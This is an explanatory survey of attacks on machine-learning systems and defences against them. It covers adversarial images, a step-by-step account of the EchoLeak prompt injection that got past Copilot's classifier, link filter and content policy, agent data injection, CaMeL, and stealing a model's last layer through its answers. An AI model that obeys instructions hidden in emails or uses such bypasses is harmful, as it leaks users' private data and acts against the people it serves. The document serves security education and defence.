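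In October, the startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding security flaws. After several days of failed attempts, its researchers used AI agents to target the third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

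Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details of some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral did not reach the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and failing to disclose everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services, so it benefits from an alarming report, while Anthropic has an interest in playing down the intrusion. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and said that Anthropic could have done much better.

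It is unclear from the accounts of the intrusion whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so the intrusion can't be used to judge the defences around them. But a hostile intruder could use staff records and internal messages to identify employees with access to the weights, then deceive, bribe or blackmail them.

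## Use-time attack by altered images

In December 2014, three researchers at Google published *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which showed how a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made a neural network called GoogLeNet classify it as a gibbon. They changed each colour value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. People couldn't see the change, but the network went from 57.7 per cent confidence in "panda" to 99.3 per cent confidence in "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Examples*, an online commentary on the paper.

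Using altered images to attack an AI system is an evasion attack, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. An attacker who has such an image only has to submit it, as any user might.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had made the discovery about a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image and every network they tried. For example, they got the image classifier AlexNet to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Their search was slow, while the method behind the panda picture needed only one step.

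### The fast gradient sign method

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, or of each colour in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method changes them all at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original list of numbers and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓL, contains one number for each pixel value, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Each pixel value therefore moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. If this would push a value past black or white, the software sets it to that limit.

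The method uses only the sign because the attacker limits how much each pixel changes, not how many pixels change. Changing every pixel by the full amount allowed then raises the loss the most, as long as the loss rises roughly in a straight line. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the change instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

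A simple classifier shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive score means "panda". The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by

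10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

A picture with a score of 0.5 now scores −0.5. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities as the small spam filter does, its probability of "panda" drops from 62 to 38 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.01, which is why ordinary camera noise rarely causes such mistakes. The spammer who added "meeting" and "agenda" to an email exploited the same weakness, but an image has thousands of values that an attacker can change.

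Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Setting ε to 0.25 changed the images visibly but left the digits readable, and it raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Goodfellow's team concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple classifier.

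The method works whether or not that explanation is right, which is still in dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the path from an image to its altered version, and found that their response is less linear in that direction than in random ones, contradicting the assumption that it is nearly linear there. Other researchers argue that the altered pixels contain patterns that do help to predict the label, which would make adversarial examples a consequence of useful learned features rather than a bug.

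### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, using the same procedure as training. They can also repeat the method in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed range. This attack, called projected gradient descent, is stronger because it can adjust as the gradient changes from step to step.

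An attacker without the weights can experiment on the live model. If the model outputs a confidence score, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, check whether the score drops, and repeat this for each pixel. Estimating a single gradient this way takes about 10,000 queries for an image with 10,000 pixel values. Trying random changes and keeping the best one is simpler, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as a plausible strategy for attackers who don't compute gradients.

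Limiting how often each user can query the model slows these experiments down, and hiding the confidence score makes each query less informative. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends both but notes that they don't help when the attacker can use the same model or a similar one elsewhere.

Adversarial examples transfer between models, so an image altered to fool one may also fool another, and an attacker can often use a similar model in place of the target. This substitute can be a public model, one trained for the purpose or a stolen copy of the target. After making the image on the substitute, the attacker needs only one query to the real system.

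Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one of six handwritten-digit classifiers also fooled the others. The share that did ranged from 2 to 87.1 per cent and was highest between two simple classifiers of the same design. Images made for the larger of two similar neural networks fooled the smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, but images made for the smaller fooled the larger only 6.6 per cent of the time. The researchers had made the changes just large enough to fool the original classifier, which left little margin for fooling another.

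Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that altered images transfer between models because models that have learned the same task tend to have similar weights. An alteration only has to move an image far enough in a direction that raises the loss, and when two models have similar weights, the same direction works for both. They tested this with a neural network and a much simpler classifier. When both got an altered digit wrong, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that the two had learned something similar, though it doesn't account for every shared mistake.

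### Altered road signs and real cars

Researchers have printed adversarial patterns on stickers and posters to make cars miss road signs, but they have mostly tested these on academic AI models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such patterns on four car models from 2023 and 2024.

The team reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign, and computed each one on two public models because the carmakers keep theirs secret. They attacked stop signs, which two of the cars recognised, and 25 mph speed limit signs, which three recognised. This made 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The team tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on an empty rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed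 it. The cars never failed this test with unaltered signs.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between models in the original papers.

One reason may be that three of the cars remembered a sign once they had seen it. After the team showed them a sign for one second and hid it for a minute, they still displayed it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90 per cent of the time at each, independently, the chance of success is only

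0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

Memory makes the opposite attack easier, because a fake sign has to fool the car only once. But memory can't explain all the results, since the car without it resisted every attack and the one that missed stop signs had it.

Three runs per combination in good weather can't give a precise success rate for any car, and carmakers may have changed their systems since. The experiment does show that an attack's success against a model in a laboratory is a poor guide to how well it works against a product. It also shows that the risk isn't zero, since one car missed a stop sign on every run with either of two stickers that the carmaker had never seen.

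### What phishers do

The best evidence on real criminals comes from phishing, in which they build fake copies of bank or company websites to steal passwords. Some detectors find the logo in a screenshot of the page and compare it with the logos of known brands. If a page has PayPal's logo but not PayPal's web address, it is probably fake.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about 9,000 webpages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that,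 in a set of 100 pages from this work, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo and 11 had a stretched one. Nobody can tell whether a blurry logo was meant to fool the detector or was copied carelessly.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found similar tricks. The researchers ran six detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and reviewed 1,000 of each detector's misses by hand. Of the 1,000 reviewed for the detector Phishpedia, 736 differed visibly from the real brand. The most common differences were an outdated logo (194 pages) and a changed logo background (157), while 88 pages had no logo.

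The other 264 pages had logos that looked right to a person. In most cases where Phishpedia had found the correct logo and its other checks didn't interfere, the similarity score was somewhat below the threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be learning to stay below it. That is possible, but the scores are weak evidence of it, because a missed page must score below the threshold whatever the attacker intended.

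The same team also altered the logos themselves on test pages with misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7 per cent of the pages with the original logos, 59.8 per cent of those with logos altered by the fast gradient sign method, and only 11.4 per cent of those with the logo removed. A page without a logo may convince fewer victims, and an attack tuned more closely to the detector might do better. Still, phishers have little reason to use the gradient method when removing the logo is simpler and worked much better in this test.

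In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their own expertise.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Researchers describe this as a min-max problem:

min over θ ( average over examples ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) )

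Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the attacker's change, which can't exceed ε at any pixel. The inner problem is to find the change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer problem is to find the weights that keep this worst-case loss as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. They attack the current model, update its weights on the altered images, and repeat.

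Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by one-step attacks, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. But when the defended network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

The defence makes training slower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used ImageNet models that their developers had trained with three attack steps per image. Each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so this training takes roughly four times as long as ordinary training.

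It also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, published up to 2024, with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests. Accuracy under attack is the share of images the model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A change of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

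| Test | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much the defences reduce accuracy, because the best undefended models often have better designs or more training data. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an undefended model of the same design for every defended ImageNet model but had to use similar designs for many of the CIFAR models.

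A company would therefore accept more mistakes every day to protect against an attack it may never face. The protection is also narrow, because these models learn to resist small changes to each pixel, and a phisher who stretches or deletes a logo changes many pixels by a lot.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a model will resist altered images, because a better attack may find a change that training missed. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for small changes. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Changing the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the share of copies giving each answer can't change much.

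Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 exactly how far an attacker can move the image without changing the winner. This distance is the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winning label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the radius is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

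Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies. The defender can then be 99.9 per cent confident that p₁ is at least 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so

R ≈ 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23

No attack within that distance can change the answer. But the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, and a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 1.23 allows only 0.003 per value, less than one brightness step. The attack in the ImageNet row of the table can change every value by four steps, which is a distance of about 6.1.

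More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy falls. The guarantee in this example requires 1,000 runs of the model for each image instead of one. That may be acceptable for a few important decisions, but not for a car that has to read signs many times a second.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many defences without such a guarantee looked strong only because researchers tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them.

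Defences often hid the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a developer can make part of a network round its numbers up to the next tenth, so that 0.31 and 0.39 both become 0.4. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method can't tell which way to change the image. But the model can still make the same mistakes. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or make the image on a substitute model and transfer it. *USENIX24 Supplementary Materials* reports that this kind of rounding was ineffective against altered logos when tested in a phishing detector.

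A defence therefore needs an adaptive test, in which testers who know how the defence works design an attack against it. If the defence adds random noise, the testers average the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a second model to reject suspicious images, they look for a change that fools both models at once. AutoAttack is useful for comparing models, but it is a fixed set of attacks, so passing it is only a minimum requirement. Adversarial training can also give developers false confidence, because a model may learn to resist the attack it trained on but remain weak against others, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns.

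Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. A company can therefore get a lot of protection from ordinary measures around the model. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The early layers block attackers who send many trial messages, and results are delayed, so spammers find it harder to learn which change worked. Companies still need adaptive tests to find out what would happen if a more capable attacker turned up.

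## Use-time attack by instructions hidden in an email

An attacker can manipulate a language model without computing gradients, because the model takes instructions in ordinary language. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as instructions against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside something the model processes for somebody else, such as a document, email or web page. The victim never sees the attacker, and the attack runs with the victim's access to files and messages.

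EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee of a company that used Copilot, and Copilot could later send the company's private data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

### How EchoLeak worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it retrieves relevant passages from their mailbox, files and Teams chats, and from internal websites. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack.

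The email first had to get into the context window. A short message on one subject would match only a few questions, so the team sent a long one covering many workplace topics. No safeguard separated strangers' emails from internal documents at this stage. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this a violation of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task.

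Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. The team got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the employee, with no mention of AI. Such an email would be hard to detect even with a better classifier, because business emails are full of instructions to their recipients.

Once the email was in the context window, the model followed the instructions hidden in it. It put the most sensitive information from the context window into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening a web address sends the whole address to the server, so anyone who opened this one would send the attacker the data.

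Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but this didn't stop the attack because the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language the answers used. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked on the link.

The team had the model present the address as the location of a picture, so that the browser would load it without a click. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser could load pictures. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other sites was. The browser sent the request containing the data to Teams, which passed it to the attacker's server.

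Copilot normally names its sources, which might have led the employee to the email. The team prevented this by including an instruction not to mention the email.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee still had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. The attack could leak only what was in the context window at the time, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had found.

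Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

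The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Invisible text in an email made the agent search the inbox for private data and then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's servers, so security software on the user's computer might not have recorded it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

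Microsoft could repair its filters, but not the underlying weakness. A language model receives trusted and untrusted text through the same channel. Developers can put markers around the untrusted text, but the markers are also tokens. The model learns in training how to respond to them, and nothing forces it to treat the marked text only as data. Ordinary computers can enforce such a boundary. An operating system can mark an area of memory as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there.

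Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the problem with a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

F(I, T, U + A) ≈ F(I + A, T, U)

F stands for the language model, and I stands for the instructions from the operator and user. T is trusted data, such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service, and U is untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted data, but the model's output is almost the same as if A had been in the instructions.

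Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would make the assistant much less useful. A user may want a list of the tasks in an email, for example. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) points out that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output. Microsoft therefore treats an injection as a security flaw only if it causes harm, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend.

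### Calendar entries and false facts

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that let an attacker steal data without using a link or picture. The Hacker News reports that the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event.

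Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. The data left through an ordinary calendar feature, so better versions of the link filter and the list of approved image sites that failed in EchoLeak wouldn't have stopped this attack.

Agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues described in July 2026, doesn't give the agent any orders. It falsifies facts that the agent relies on, and the agent then carries on with the user's task. In the same notation,

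F(I, T, U + A) ≈ F(I, T + A, U)

Agents receive emails, web pages and the results of their own actions in structured formats, where punctuation separates a trusted field, such as the sender, from an untrusted one, such as the message body. An ordinary program follows exact rules for this punctuation, but a language model infers the structure from patterns, so characters that only resemble the right punctuation can mislead it. An attacker can therefore write one email that the model interprets as two, with the second apparently from a colleague.

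The team demonstrated this on several commercial agents. A planted product review made web-browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a button the attacker had chosen. A comment on the code-sharing site GitHub that seemed to come from a project's maintainer led coding agents to run the attacker's command. In another attack, a proposed code change came with a fake record of a step in the agent's review. The agent examined the harmless code in that record, then merged the malicious code.

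The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but they based their explanations on the false facts. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid but hadn't told the team about any fix. There were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

Choi and colleagues classify agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, but the OWASP AI Exchange lists forging structured agent messages as a separate threat. Developers need to test for forged data as well as hidden instructions, because an agent that ignores nearly all such instructions may still accept a forged sender as genuine.

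### Training models to ignore injected instructions

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI puts the system's instructions first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and finally the tools. An email that an agent retrieves counts as a tool result, so it has the lowest rank. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this as a rule for narrowing down the set of acceptable responses, B, one rank at a time:

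Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. If the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and an email contains an instruction to reveal it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the email. But taken literally, the rule also requires the model to obey any instruction in an email that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. An instruction to add a picture to the answer might not conflict, so the developer also has to state that retrieved text has no authority.

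Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow this ranking. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on GPT-5 Mini and revised it. Short programs checked whether GPT-5 Mini's responses followed the higher-ranked instruction, and training rewarded those that did. After training, the share of responses that followed it increased from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent against people who adapted their attacks to the model. Many of the tests involved conflicts between users and developers, so these figures don't measure resistance to injected emails specifically. The trained model was slightly worse at ordinary chat, where it beat an older OpenAI model in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 before training.

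A public competition gives a better idea of how well models from 2025 resisted indirect injection. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

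The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 would work is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63 per cent

Participants had an easier task than a real attacker because they could see the conversation leading up to the injected text and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the total includes trial runs they never submitted for judging, which lowers the success rate.

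Fixed tests can make models look safer than they are. Choi and colleagues tried 935 hidden-instruction attacks from an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, on an agent using GPT-5.2, with no defence beyond the model's training. Only 0.2 per cent succeeded. Their 108 data-injection attacks, which plant false data, succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. Training had taught the model to distinguish instructions from data, but that didn't help it recognise false data.

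Developers can also mark untrusted text to help the model recognise it. Microsoft's Spotlighting puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or converts it into another encoding. Developers then use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft calls this a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee to stop them.

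### Detecting injected text

A detector is meant to catch an injection before the model can act on it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for instance, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, and the application can block any text it flags. Choi and colleagues tested a similar classifier from Meta, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which flagged 326 of the 935 hidden-instruction attacks and none of the 108 data-injection attacks. The data-injection attacks used false data, without the suspicious instructions that the classifier had learned to recognise.

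They also tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether an agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the data-injection attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, only one of them for the right reason. An agent that has accepted false data is still working on the user's task, so its actions look appropriate.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that catching 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers can look for wording that gets through the filter, whereas ordinary errors don't adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily get past systems previously reported to have an attack success rate of zero.

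Detection can still help after an attack. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording which chunks of text the software retrieved for each answer. Investigators could then trace a leak to a particular email even if the assistant never mentioned it.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple way to check whether an agent could leak private data. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. Copilot met all three conditions because it could read company files, retrieve a stranger's email and display a picture from the internet.

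This kind of theft requires an assistant that can read outside content, access private data and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents it, and companies have usually fixed such flaws by stopping the assistant from sending data out. But an assistant that can't see mail from outside the company can't summarise the whole inbox, and one that can't send anything out can't reply to a customer. Users can also recreate the combination by connecting several tools to one agent. A single GitHub tool had all three abilities, because it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

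The trifecta doesn't cover every kind of harm. A planted review that makes a shopping agent click "Buy Now" can cost the user money without leaking any private data.

Least privilege also limits this kind of damage. An agent that compares products doesn't need permission to buy them, and one that books meetings may need the calendar but not the mailbox. Copilot can normally use the same files as its user, although administrators can stop it from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. Ravia says that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Withholding files from Copilot could still have reduced what the attack could steal, but Copilot then couldn't have answered legitimate questions about them.

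Some actions can wait for the user's approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to send it. If there are too many approval requests, people start approving them without reading them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a more restrictive approach, developed by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, that prevents agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

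### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use private data and untrusted content but controls what it can do with them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

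The first model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that opens the notes, finds the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it. A second, quarantined model extracts the two details from the notes. It can't use any tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program.

Instructions hidden in the email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To counter this, the software that runs the program attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything the program computes from it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software checks the tags against security policies, also written in Python, each time the program calls a tool. One policy might allow emails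 to trusted addresses and ask the user about any others.

This protection depends on having the right policies, not on a model recognising the attack. In EchoLeak the data left through a picture in Copilot's answer, so a policy that checked only outgoing emails would have missed it. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, then tested this version against their data-injection attacks. The table compares it with two other defences, all using GPT-5.2.

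| Defence | Data-injection attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts actions by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The random tags make it hard for an attacker to forge a particular field, such as a sender's name. They didn't prevent attacks that added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent included in a total.

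CaMeL without policies let 25 per cent of the attacks succeed, because the false data misled the quarantined model. With policies, the normal version let 23.1 per cent succeed, partly because a bug removed the tags from values that the quarantined model had extracted. The strict version also tracks indirect effects. For example, if a program sends a message only when an email contains a certain word, the message depends on untrusted data even if none of its text comes from the email. The strict version stopped every attack but also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

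Someone also has to write and update the policies. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the program without seeing the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of strictly separating planning from data.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages and a third coordinated the other two. Each used CaMeL, without additional security policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, then included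 it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

The team solved this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the new method. The 0.2 per cent figure may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it, as the team did with the applicant database.

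The new method made agents less useful, but the loss was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest of the five tested. The tests ran without additional security policies, so they don't show whether better models would reduce the much larger loss of usefulness under CaMeL's strict version.

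## Use-time copying of a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's weights or abilities by collecting its answers. The small spam filter is easy to copy because it has only four weights. Suppose someone sends it an email containing just the word "winner", and it reports a spam probability of 0.88. Reversing the formula for the probability gives the score:

s = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

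This is the weight of "winner", and three more one-word emails reveal the other weights.

Nobody can copy all of a large language model's weights from its answers, because each answer depends on billions of weights in many layers. In 2024, however, researchers recovered one layer from each of two commercial models. Companies worry more about distillation, in which a competitor trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but can do many of the same tasks.

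### The last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the last layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of d numbers, h. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, contains a score for every token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the model's width, d. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

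Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four words and d is 2. The attacker sends three prompts and sees the scores, but not W or h.

| Word | Hidden row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for prompt 3 are those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the scores for prompts 1 and 2, because h has only two numbers that can vary. The attacker concludes that d is 2.

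Real scores contain rounding errors, so the columns never combine exactly. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a table and gives each a size, called its singular value. The singular values here are 8.9, 4.0 and 0. With rounding, the third would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker estimates the model's width by counting the values before the sharp drop. This method gave 2,047 for Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048.

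The attacker can also use the first two columns as a copy of W. In this copy, "cat" has the weights (1, 3), "dog" (2, 1), "fish" (3, 4) and "bird" (0, 5). These aren't the real weights, but the relationships are right, since "fish" is still the sum of "cat" and "dog". For a real model, the attacker takes the columns from the decomposition, which uses all the queries. Either way, the copy is WG, where G is an unknown table with d rows and d columns. More queries can't reveal G, because a model with the last layer WG and the inner numbers G⁻¹h would give exactly the same scores:

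(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

### Five OpenAI models

Commercial services didn't show all the scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's programming interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let developers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias, B, to four tokens at a time. This pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, R. For each of the four tokens,

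zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B

so every query revealed four scores relative to R. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list for one prompt.

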